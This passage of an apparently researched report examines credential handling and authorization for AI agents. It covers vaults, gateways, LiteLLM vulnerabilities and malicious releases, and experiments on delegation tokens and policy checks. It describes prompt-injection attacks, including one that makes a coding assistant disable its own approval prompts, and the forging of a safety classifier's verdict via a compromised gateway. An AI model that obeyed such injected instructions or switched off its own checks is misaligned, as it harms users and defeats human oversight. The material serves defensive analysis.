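Some outside services do not support OAuth, so a tool server that calls them has to hold a key or a password. The first sample MCP servers also used personal access tokens for GitHub and a username and password for the Postgres database, and Skverer says thousands of developers followed their example.

Giving each agent its own credential takes engineering time. Half of Baron's respondents estimated that authentication for a typical agent takes at least one day, and 27% put it at four days or more. At two days each, setting up 40 agents would take the shop 80 working days, while connecting another agent to an existing key might take minutes. Staff may also have no procedure to follow. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, fewer than a quarter of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

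Replacing a key can cause an outage if someone misses a copy. GitGuardian explains that one key may sit in build systems, software images and several repositories, so many teams leave it alone rather than risk breaking something. The company also analysed secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 machines, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. If the shop replaced its payment key but missed the copy in a nightly refund job, that night's refunds would fail. Short-lived tokens remove the need to find every copy, but each renewal risks an outage.

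### Vaults and brokers

The usual interim measure is a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them to approved programs. Astrix published a free tool for using one, the MCP Secret Wrapper, with its study. The wrapper fetches the payment key from the vault, puts it in an environment variable and starts the refunds server. The key no longer has to appear in a configuration file, so a developer cannot publish it by committing that file.

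Even then, the key is still in the server's environment, where an attacker who can run code inside the server can read it, so Skverer's claim that no exposed secrets remain on the machine goes too far. The vault can replace the key automatically, but a server that received the old key at startup would need a restart to get the new one.

A broker keeps the key to itself and adds it to each outgoing request, as the proxy for Claude Tag does.

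| Question | Key in a configuration file | Vault supplies the key at startup | Broker adds the key to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the key? | Anyone who can read the file | The running server | The broker |
| What can an intruder in the server do? | Copy the key and use it anywhere | Copy the key and use it anywhere | Send requests that the broker accepts |
| Which caller does the payment provider's log show? | The holder of the shared key | The holder of the shared key | The holder of the shared key |

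Storing a key in a vault or using it through a broker does not narrow what the key permits, as Skverer acknowledges for the wrapper. For example, a payment key that can refund any order can still do so after the shop moves it to a vault. A broker could add its own limits, but someone would have to write them.

Programs can also leak a secret after retrieving it from the vault. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that stored secrets in the way their platform recommends but appeared to write them to logs that anyone could read. Manual checks confirmed 94 of the 500 cases they sampled, so the real total is probably closer to 180. Chen and colleagues found 352 skills that exposed sensitive values through debugging messages and similar output. Agent frameworks pass this output to the model, which can then repeat the secret to anyone who asks. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings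 that resembled API keys in the public posts of 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but did not test whether any of them worked.

Staff also bypass vaults by pasting keys into tools such as Slack and Jira while they deal with urgent problems. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of internal leaks occurred only in such tools, outside code.

The program also needs a credential to open the vault. It can use a workload identity instead of storing another static key, but the vault remains a valuable target. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its store of application secrets and advised users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the incident does not prove the intruder took every secret.

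Moving credentials to a vault also does not stop agents from sharing them. The vault's log can show which agents fetched a shared accounting key, but the accounting service still cannot identify which agent is using it.

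## Reported vulnerabilities and attacks

Moving keys into a vault or gateway protects them only if that service rejects unauthorised callers. The best-documented failures concern LiteLLM, the open-source gateway whose example admin key worked on nearly a tenth of public installations. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reports that it is downloaded 97 million times a month. In 2026, researchers reported several flaws in its access checks, and attackers twice published malicious versions of the software.

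The table lists the main flaws by their numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers have used.

| Flaw | What the gateway failed to ensure | Who could use the flaw | Fixed in version | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Text sent as a key could not act as a database command | Anyone who could reach the gateway | 1.83.7 | Attacks within 36 hours of disclosure |
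| CVE-2026-59822 | A caller with an invalid key got no further | Anyone who could reach the gateway | 1.84.0 | On CISA's list since 2 September |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Only administrators could start programs on the machine | Anyone with a key | 1.83.7 | On CISA's list since June |
| CVE-2026-47101 | A new key gave no more access than its owner had | Any ordinary user | 1.83.14 | Researchers' demonstration |
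| CVE-2026-47102 | Users could not change their own role | Any ordinary user, with the help of CVE-2026-47101 | 1.83.10 | Researchers' demonstration |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Uploaded guardrail code stayed in its sandbox | Ordinary users at first, then only administrators | 1.83.10 | Researchers' demonstration |

### Key checks that let strangers in

A gateway must check keys on requests from strangers, so a mistake in that code is exposed to anyone who can reach it. In CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM, a caller could send text in place of a key, and the database would treat that text as part of a command. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Security Update*, the company's April notice, that they released the fix before they published the flaw. Attackers therefore had to find operators who had not yet upgraded, and they exploited the flaw within 36 hours of disclosure, according to SC Media's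 *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*.

The flaw could let an attacker read and change the gateway's database. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) explains that LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in that database and keeps the decryption key on the gateway's machine. An attacker who only copied the database would still have needed the decryption key. An attacker who could also change records might have gained access to the gateway itself, which decrypts the provider keys whenever it uses them.

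CVE-2026-59822 came from LiteLLM's support for two kinds of credential. LiteLLM can also stand in front of tool servers, some of which accept their own OAuth tokens, so the gateway had a separate path for tokens that were not LiteLLM keys. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-59822*, when the key check failed, that path gave the request an empty identity and let it continue to the tools. Shriki found that this bypass worked on hundreds of public gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers tried one-character tokens on decoy gateways that Wiz ran for 90 days.

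LiteLLM had released the fixed version by 1 June, three months before CISA listed the flaw. The general remedy is to end the request when validation fails, and to have all later code refuse any request that has no identity.

If the shop had connected its refunds server to such a gateway and given the gateway a credential for that server, a stranger could have called `create_refund` through the gateway. The refunds server would have correctly identified the gateway as its caller. The refund would still have failed if the server had required a signed customer token, because the stranger had none.

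Two other flaws depended on how the operator had set up the gateway. CVE-2026-48710 could open management functions to strangers who altered the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site it is for, but only if three conditions held at once. CVE-2026-35030 let callers bypass authentication on gateways that accept signed JWTs. This option is off by default, and LiteLLM stresses that the default configuration was safe. An operator who wanted to replace static keys with signed tokens, as most guidance for agents recommends, would have switched it on.

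A further flaw, CVE-2026-145672, became public on 6 December. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* entry (2026) rates it as critical because it lets callers read files on the gateway without logging in. Provider keys in a LiteLLM configuration file are unencrypted, so reading that file could expose all of some operators' keys. Versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 fix the flaw.

### Permissions that users could give themselves

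CVE-2026-47101 let any user of the LiteLLM gateway create a key that could call every function, including those reserved for administrators. Ordinary users can create keys for their own programs and can give each key a list of the functions it may call. The list is supposed to narrow what the user's role permits, but the gateway did not check it against the role when creating the key. One part of the code used the list only to restrict calls, but another allowed calls that the role did not permit if the function was on the list.

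A user with such a key could reach the function for editing user records. The function checked that users edited only their own record but did not check which fields they changed, so a user could make themselves an administrator (CVE-2026-47102).

The same key gave access to the guardrail settings. LiteLLM lets administrators upload a guardrail as Python code, which the gateway runs in a sandbox. The sandbox did not block Python's ordinary functions, so the code could do anything the gateway could (CVE-2026-40217). The security firm X41 D-Sec had independently found a way to escape the sandbox through the page for testing guardrails. In September Shriki reported another code-execution flaw in the same feature, CVE-2026-59821, which let a logged-in attacker take full control of the machine.

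Obsidian Security attributes the whole chain to the repeated assumption that an earlier part of the program had already made the check. The code that admitted requests trusted the list in the key, and the functions behind it trusted that code. Each function needs its own check on the action it is about to perform. The refunds server does this by looking up the owner of order 8812 even when the token is valid.

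LiteLLM took more than two months to fix the flaws, which Obsidian reported on 19 February. Five days after the report, LiteLLM restricted guardrail uploads to administrators. The list of permitted functions was harder to fix, because every function that created or changed a key stored the list without checking it. Version 1.83.14, released on 25 April, completed the repair. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* reports that the public announcement followed on 15 June, and that operators who had upgraded only to 1.83.7, to fix CVE-2026-42271, were still vulnerable to the new attack chain.

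CVE-2026-42271 was a missing permission check. LiteLLM can start tool servers as programs on its own machine, and the functions for testing such a server ran commands for any caller with a key. On Wiz's decoys, attackers exploited this to install cryptocurrency-mining software. The patches still let administrators start programs this way, which The Hacker News (2026) calls a design trade-off, so anyone who becomes an administrator can run code on the gateway.

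Check Point, another security company, described a similar flaw, CVE-2026-35029, in October. It let any user, even one with read-only access, reach the gateway's central configuration and replace the administrator's credentials. LiteLLM had fixed it in version 1.83.0 and noted that an attacker needed a valid key. This requirement offers little protection in an agent deployment, because every agent has a key and keys often leak, as the earlier counts show.

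A server can also fail to keep its customers' data separate. Asana, which sells project-management software, opened an MCP server to customers in May 2025. In June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users from another. Asana took the server offline for almost two weeks and notified about 1,000 customers. It said the bug was not the result of an intrusion and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. The server needed to check which organisation owned each record before returning it. Stronger authentication would not have helped, because the users concerned had signed in properly.

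### Credentials that escaped from the services holding them

LiteLLM's guardrails leaked credentials as well. If a custom guardrail included the whole request in its result, LiteLLM logged everything in it, including the header with the caller's key. LiteLLM reported the problem on 18 March and said its duration was unknown. Administrators could read the keys in spending records, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system. A classifier doesn't need the caller's key to judge a message, so a gateway can remove the header before the guardrail runs.

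CVE-2026-59823, the other flaw that Check Point described, let attackers redirect the gateway's requests to their own server. The gateway still attached the provider's key, so the attackers received it. Woollacott reports that the attack required only an ordinary account. A broker that adds keys to outgoing requests therefore has to tie each key to its provider's address and prevent ordinary users from changing that address.

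The most widespread known theft of this type involved Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft. Drift answers visitors on companies' websites and connects to those companies' Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to export data from these accounts over about ten days. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 700 organisations that may have been affected, and found that the attackers searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

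Salesforce received genuine tokens for an application that its customers had approved. Binding the tokens to private keys would have stopped an attacker who had only the tokens, but not one who could also use the keys in Drift's systems. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss in either case, since a chat agent rarely needs to export all of a company's support cases.

### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

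On 24 March attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs get their components. Both versions contained code that stole credentials. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software and that attackers had compromised earlier. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

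The build system lacked internal separation, so a scanner that only needed to read code could also access the credentials for publishing it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March, built by a new system that isolates the stages of a release from one another. Australian police later charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the attack.

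The new system did not prevent a second attack in October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give an unusually full account of it:

1. On 27 May someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
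2. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used that key to enter the agent platform.
3. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to an owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. GitHub treated it as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker met no further prompts.
4. The attacker used the build system to collect more credentials, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
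5. On 21 October the attacker switched off the protections on the release repository, pointed it at malicious code and published version 1.107.0.

An agent that proposes code changes needs to create a branch and open a request for review. A token limited to those actions would have given the attacker much less access to start with, and a separate identity for the platform would have made its activity easier to tell apart from the owner's. Revoking the key in May would have blocked this route.

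The company noticed the release after about 80 minutes. PyPI stopped distributing it after an hour and 43 minutes. The versions in Docker's registry stayed available almost an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

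LiteLLM began revoking every token in its internal systems. In November it also replaced its long-lived key for signing releases with keyless signing, which leaves no signing key to steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped this attack, because the company's own release system signed the malicious version.

Users who upgrade promptly close known flaws but also risk installing malicious releases. Waiting 24 hours after each release would have avoided all three malicious versions of LiteLLM and still installed the fix for CVE-2026-42208 before the reported attacks. But attackers may exploit the next flaw sooner, and if everyone waited a day, fewer people would be running a malicious release early enough to notice it.

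LiteLLM has since opened a private registry where it distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. It argues that AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into a working attack. But anyone who doesn't receive the private version remains vulnerable for longer to attackers who find the flaw independently.

### Approval settings within an agent's reach

The October attacker first tried to change the release repository through the normal process, with proposals that looked legitimate, but could not get the required human approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token, which came from the agent platform, to disable the approval requirement. The credential that LiteLLM gave its coding agents could therefore remove the approval rules that applied to their work.

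A second rule protected publication. Normally an authorised engineer started a release, and it was then approved from a special account that could only be used on a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

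A rule that compares people instead of accounts would still have allowed the release, because the two accounts belonged to different people. The device in the office was a better safeguard, because a copied token could not substitute for it. However, Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule too. They think the attacker used separate identities to leave less conspicuous traces in the logs. The company said in its first report that the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls", but the controls were not independent, because one token could switch them off.

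An agent can change its own approval setting even when no attacker has access to the network. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could edit the settings file that determined whether it had to ask before running commands. The assistant needed permission to write files in the project, and the settings file was one of them. A hidden instruction in a project could therefore make the assistant turn off the approval prompts and then run commands on the developer's machine. Binding an approval to exact arguments doesn't prevent this attack, because the agent removes the need for approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, that August.

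### The case for and against a central gateway

A gateway concentrates risk because of the data it holds and its position in the deployment. An intruder on a LiteLLM gateway can obtain the provider keys, customers' conversations, the database password and the credentials of any connected tools. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports Wiz's conclusion that companies should protect gateways like their most critical systems rather than treat them as developer tools.

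Obsidian Security considers control over the model's answers more serious than data theft. Its researchers connected Claude Code to a gateway they had taken over. When the developer typed only "hello", the researchers replaced the model's reply with a command of their own. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier decides whether each command is safe, but the request to the classifier went through the same gateway, and the researchers altered it to make the command appear acceptable. An attacker who controls the gateway can write the model's output directly and doesn't have to persuade the model, as an attacker using prompt injection does.

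The shop's refund agent would be open to the same attack. An intruder could forge a proposed refund. If the classifier reached its own model through that gateway, the intruder could forge the "routine" label too, so the classifier adds independent protection only if its requests take a different route. The refunds server would still reject a refund to a stranger's card, because its rule relies on the shop's records and the customer's token. Staff would still see any refund over £100.

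LiteLLM defends central control on the grounds that shared agents need it. In the company's example, a finance agent serves several business units, and the gateway has to identify who started each request, which models and tools they may use, and whose budget to charge. LiteLLM argues that a single control plane, its term for one place to administer models, tools and agents, keeps access, credentials, spending and audit records tied to the right caller. A gateway also limits where keys can leak. If 40 agents each held a provider's key, it could leak from any of them. With a gateway, the operator has one service to upgrade and one place to cut off an agent.

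These benefits depend on the identity checks that failed in the cases above. When CVE-2026-59822 gave a caller an empty identity, the gateway could not attribute the request to a caller. A central gateway is also a common point of failure. In September, LiteLLM recorded an outage at one large customer, whose users received thousands of errors as the gateway ran out of memory. A change that hid credentials in error records caused the outage by making the records grow with every retry.

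The argument for a gateway is strongest when the gateway handles only model requests. It is useful to have spending limits and usage records in one place, and the gateway can provide both without holding the payment provider's key or running uploaded code. Federated identity weakens the older argument that a gateway keeps provider keys away from agents, because each agent can now obtain its own short-lived token.

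Putting models, tools and agents behind one administrator role is harder to justify when that role can also run code on the machine. An organisation that wants the convenience of gateways can still run separate ones for models and tools, keep the administration pages on a private network and block outgoing connections to unknown addresses. eSecurity Planet recommends similar limits. Blocking those connections would have hindered exploitation of CVE-2026-59823, which relied on the gateway sending a key to an attacker's server.

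### What case reports leave out

These cases establish that each failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was downloaded 49,000 times, but the number of victims is not known from this count because automated systems may download the same package many times. By late October, Martin had found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach from the release, but there may still have been victims, since the attacker was already testing stolen credentials. Wiz's decoys show which flaws attackers try, but not how many real gateways they entered.

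Attacks that are hard to notice are the least likely to be reported. The October attacker had access to LiteLLM's systems for 11 days before alerting the company by publishing the malicious version. An intruder who only copied keys and left might never have been detected. Theft of the callers' keys that the guardrail logged would also be hard to detect, because an investigator can't easily tell whether someone who opened a log copied a key from it.

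LiteLLM's long list of reported flaws may be due as much to closer examination as to weaker code, because popular open-source products receive disproportionate attention. Obsidian Security chose LiteLLM because it was widely used and open source, and Wiz's researchers had Claude Code search its code for weaknesses. Both approaches work less well on a commercial gateway whose code is secret. LiteLLM also pays outsiders for certain reports and has commissioned audits, and in July it announced 38 security fixes in a single update.

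Contest rules also affect which vulnerabilities become public. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes preparing attacks on LiteLLM for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that requires targets to run in their default configuration. The team had found other flaws that could be exploited without logging in, but could not enter them because they relied on unusual settings. Operators often change the default settings, so the excluded flaws may be the ones that affect them.

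## Experiments on proposed defences

Experiments on a defence can measure its costs, in failed tasks and added delay, as well as the attacks it stops.

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash proposed in March 2026, deals with work that one agent passes to another. Suppose the shop splits its support agent into an orchestrator, which talks to the customer, and a specialist, which handles refunds by calling the refunds server.

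### One token for the whole chain

Under AIP, a single token travels down this chain, and each agent that passes it on adds a signed block:

1. The shop's sign-in system creates the token for customer 5531 and signs its first block. The block allows order lookups and refunds, sets a ceiling of £300, permits up to three delegations and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The orchestrator adds a block that names the specialist, allows only refunds and lowers the ceiling to £240. The block must also give a reason, such as "refund for a broken lamp". The orchestrator signs it with its own key and does not need to contact a server.
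3. The specialist sends the whole token with its refund request. The refunds server looks up the public keys, verifies both signatures and applies the limits in every block.
4. After the refund, the specialist can add a block that records the result and the cost.

A permission survives only if every block allows it. If P₀ is the set of tools in the sign-in system's block and P₁ the set in the orchestrator's, the specialist may use P₀ ∩ P₁:

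```text
{look up order, refund} ∩ {refund} = {refund}
ceiling = min(£300, £240) = £240
```

The specialist cannot restore order lookups by adding another block, because the server rejects any block that widens an earlier one. AIP takes this structure from Biscuit, an existing token format, and adds rules for finding an agent's public key and for carrying the token over MCP, ordinary HTTP and A2A, a protocol for calls between agents. For a single call with no further delegation, AIP uses a signed JWT, which its holder cannot narrow.

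The £240 limit applies to each refund, not to the total. AIP does not track spending, so the specialist could use the same token for two refunds of £240, and the refunds server would have to detect the repeat. A thief who copies the token can replay it until it expires, unless another layer prevents this. The final block is the specialist's own account of its work, and the block's signature proves only who wrote it.

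### AIP's delay and attack tests

AIP adds little delay. In Prakash's tests on one computer, verifying a single-call token took 0.049 milliseconds (ms) with the Rust version and 0.189 ms with the Python version. Even after five delegations, verification took less than 1 ms, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In ten runs of a complete hand-off between two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 ms of an average 2,749 ms. These figures leave out the delays of a real network, such as the time to fetch another company's public key.

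Prakash also ran six attacks 100 times each against AIP and against an ordinary signed JWT:

| Attack | Rejected by AIP | Rejected with an ordinary JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool outside the delegated permissions | 100% | 100% |
| Delegate more often than the token permits | 100% | 0% |
| Use an expired token | 100% | 100% |
| Use a token signed with the wrong key | 100% | 100% |
| Delegate without giving a reason | 100% | 0% |
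| Alter the token | 100% | 100% |

In a separate test, AIP rejected all 100 attempts to widen a token's permissions. These results show that the software enforces its own rules. Verification gives the same answer each time, so the 600 attempts are closer to six tests than to 600. The ordinary JWT failed only where it lacks a rule that AIP has, and Prakash did not test OAuth token exchange, the closer competitor to AIP.

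### New tokens or existing standards

Prakash argues that OAuth token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, and that only the authorization server can narrow a token. SPIFFE identifies a program but does not carry delegated permissions. Prakash adds that SPIFFE certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents, but gives no measurement of the delay.

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues would combine existing standards instead. The shop's chain could then work like this:

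1. The shop's authorization server gives the orchestrator a token for customer 5531, with the specialist as its audience.
2. The orchestrator calls the specialist with this token. The specialist authenticates with its own workload credential and exchanges the token for one that permits only `refunds:create` at the refunds server.
3. The refunds server verifies the authorization server's signature. The subject field names the customer, and nested actor fields can name the specialist and the orchestrator.

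The actor fields provide the record that Prakash objected was missing. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that token exchange has these fields but does not itself give each new token narrower permissions than the last. The shop would have to add that rule to its authorization server. South likewise lists as an unsolved problem chains of agents that have no clear way to narrow permissions.

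| Question | AIP | Combined standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the permissions? | The orchestrator | The authorization server |
| What stops the specialist from widening them? | The refunds server's check of every block | The authorization server's policy at the exchange |
| Who signs the record of the chain? | Each agent that delegates | The authorization server |
| What happens if the authorization server is down? | Agents can still delegate with tokens they hold | The specialist cannot obtain a new token |
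| How can the shop stop a chain early? | It has to wait for the token to expire | It can refuse the next exchange, but tokens already issued may keep working |

The existing standards are the better choice for the shop. It runs the agents and the refunds server, so one more call to its own authorization server adds little overhead and lets it stop a delegation chain there. AIP is more useful when agents at several companies delegate to one another without a shared authorization server, though a company that receives a token must still decide whether to trust whoever signed the first block.

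The combined standards have not had a comparable test. At a June meeting recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", another participant asked for it to cover chains of several agents, and Carleton asked for specific example deployments. Prakash criticises an early version of the draft for its unfinished authorisation section, which the July revision filled in. Prakash leaves a comparison with OAuth 2.1 to future work, so nobody has yet measured both designs on the same chain.

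### Two deployments without attack tests

*Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (Chinthareddy, 2025) gives some evidence of the delay that existing standards add. It describes a prototype that connected GitHub Copilot in VS Code to an MCP server through a company sign-in system. The server checked each token and could require a particular scope for each tool. Checking a token took about 5 ms when the server already had the signing keys and 25 to 35 ms when it had to fetch them. A complete tool call took 90 to 120 ms.

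Setup caused more trouble than slow performance did. The most common problem was registering the editor with the sign-in system, especially where that system did not support dynamic registration. Administrators also often forgot to permit the local return addresses that VS Code uses. Open registration would have removed some of this work, but it was the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found in live servers. Chinthareddy did not test the prototype against attacks, so the case study shows that the design is practical but not how well it resists misuse.

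*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that move data and run calculations on supercomputers through Globus, a set of research services that use OAuth. The team, from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, ran the tool servers in each user's trusted environment because a remotely hosted server would have had to pass tokens securely, refresh them and request new scopes in the middle of a task. A shared component in that environment signs the user in and requests further scopes when needed.

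This arrangement avoids a central server that holds many scientists' tokens, and users keep direct control of their sign-ins. It also lets a misled agent run code on a supercomputer with the user's access, and the team did not test for that. The shop could not use this design for refunds, because it would have to put authority over its merchant account on customers' computers.

### Policy checks on each call

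Most experiments that include attacks place a check between the model and its tools. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a gateway on a separate machine. Users sign every message they send. The gateway links each of the agent's tool calls to the latest verified message, then checks whether the message's sender may make that call under a policy that the agent cannot read or change. The gateway can also hold the tools' credentials and add them only to approved calls.

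Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows from the set-up, because the attacker was always a user without the owner's rights and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. The gateway's decision took at most 0.03 ms, apparently excluding the network trip to the gateway.

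A more informative experiment compared components on nine attack scenarios. The full design blocked all nine, rules about tool arguments alone blocked four, and delegation tokens in the style of AIP blocked none. The argument rules missed the five scenarios in which an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needed. The AIP result shows that even a perfect record of delegation cannot replace a check on what the call will do. It does not show that AIP itself is ineffective, because Kodathala rebuilt the rival designs in simplified form and AIP is meant to work alongside a policy engine.

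The widely used AgentDojo benchmark allows somewhat better comparisons because the people who designed the defences did not write its attacks. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated services, such as a bank or an office workspace, and hides hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives results for Progent, which checks every tool name and argument against rules. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates results for simpler defences on 76 tasks. One of these defences has a model choose the tools for a task before the agent reads any outside data.

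| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's rules | GPT-4o | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |
| Tools chosen in advance | GPT-4o | 6.5% | 69.7%, against 67.1% undefended |
| Classifier for injected instructions | GPT-4o | 7.9% | 42.1%, against 67.1% undefended |
| Kodathala's list of known payees | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% with and without the defence | Fell from 100% to 80% |

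Choosing the tools in advance stopped about as many attacks as the classifier and preserved far more of the agent's usefulness. In the shop, a customer who asks where her parcel is would get an agent without the refund tool, so a hidden instruction could not trigger a refund. The method does not prevent this if she asks for a refund, because the agent then needs the tool.

Kodathala's row shows why older results are a poor guide to current models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Fable 5 both resisted the benchmark's attacks without the gateway, though each condition included only 20 combinations of task and attack. The gateway therefore could not improve their scores, and it prevented each model from making one legitimate payment to a new payee. With the gateway in place, however, the models attempted seven calls that the attacker wanted, including two password changes, and the gateway blocked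 all seven.

Muruaga avoids depending on the model's resistance by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. The defence under test tracks what an agent has already done and narrows permissions whenever one agent delegates to another. Each scope has four parts: resources *R*, actions *A*, classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. Delegation combines the parent's scope with the limits for the new agent's role:

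```text
(R₁ ∩ R₂,  A₁ ∩ A₂,  D₁ ∩ D₂,  X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

Delegation cannot add permissions, and any new prohibitions are added to the existing ones. Unlike in AIP, a trusted service calculates the new scope, so an orchestrator cannot pass on all its permissions by mistake. For example, the refund specialist might be allowed to read customer records and to send messages, but not to do both in one session.

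On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks that send data to an outsider fell from 75–100% to zero. Declaring the task's purpose at the start reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. But the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The check took at most 0.24 ms in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle machine. The guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if the operator has listed them all.

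### Attacks written by outsiders

The largest experiment used attacks from people who were paid to succeed. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, describes a public contest with a $6,500 prize fund, in which participants tried to talk a payment agent into breaking its rules. Uchibeke, whose company developed the check under test, replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, with and without it. At three levels of the contest, the policy allowed payments only to approved recipients:

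| Result at these three levels | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tests | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Successful payments | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Payments to recipients not on the list | 140 | 0 |

The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it evaluated, so it did not reach zero forbidden payments by stopping payments in general. But without the check, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of tests. Half of those 140 payments came from two of the 790 contest sessions, so they represent few independent attacks. The participants also could not adapt their messages to each of the 14 models.

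*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports an earlier result from the same contest. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. However, the restrictive policy blocked all payments, so the agent could not do its job. The median decision took 53 ms, far longer than Kodathala's local check but much shorter than a model call of a second or more.

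### Credentials outside the agent's process

A policy check protects only the calls that pass through it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. If only the gateway holds the credentials for the service, an agent that bypasses the gateway cannot authenticate to the service.

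*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests this separation on a commercial product, Corvic Security Vault, whose maker employs the researchers. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding the key. The researchers looked for the key in the sandbox's environment variables, request headers and usual credential files and did not find it. They also sent requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive, and none received the key. All 16 probes gave the expected security result.

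Another connection in the same tests failed because the provider expected its key in the web address, but the vault was set to send it in a header. Nothing leaked, but an operator in a hurry might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the agent's configuration. The tests used sixteen hand-picked probes, which left many routes untried, including redirects that might carry a key to another site.

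### Renewal and revocation

None of these experiments measures how quickly a withdrawn permission stops working, or what happens to a task when renewal fails. AIP relies on tokens that expire within an hour. An agent may publish the address of a revocation list, but Prakash's software does not check the list. The Corvic researchers did not test token refresh, although they advise operators to test refresh, expiry and revocation themselves.

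Newer designs at least specify revocation. In *AgentCap* (2026), the verifier checks every link of a delegation chain for revocation on each use, without reusing earlier results. If the shop withdrew the orchestrator's rights, the specialist's next refund request would fail, whereas an AIP token could keep working for up to 30 minutes. But the refunds server would need current revocation data for every call, which brings back some of the dependence on a central service that AIP avoids.

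Revoking access is more complicated when an agent works for several others. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a design that revokes one link at a time and keeps a shared agent's access while another valid path to it remains. If a second orchestrator also used the refund specialist, revoking the first orchestrator's link would leave the specialist working for the second. A useful test would withdraw a permission while a refund was waiting for approval and measure how long the old token still worked.

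### Attacks that survive correct authentication

The attacks that still succeed mostly use permissions the agent already has. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and tests them on AgentDojo. In the benchmark's simulated bank, attack success fell from more than 44% to zero with both models tested. However, injected instructions still diverted payments to the user's existing payees. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, because no written rule forbade it.

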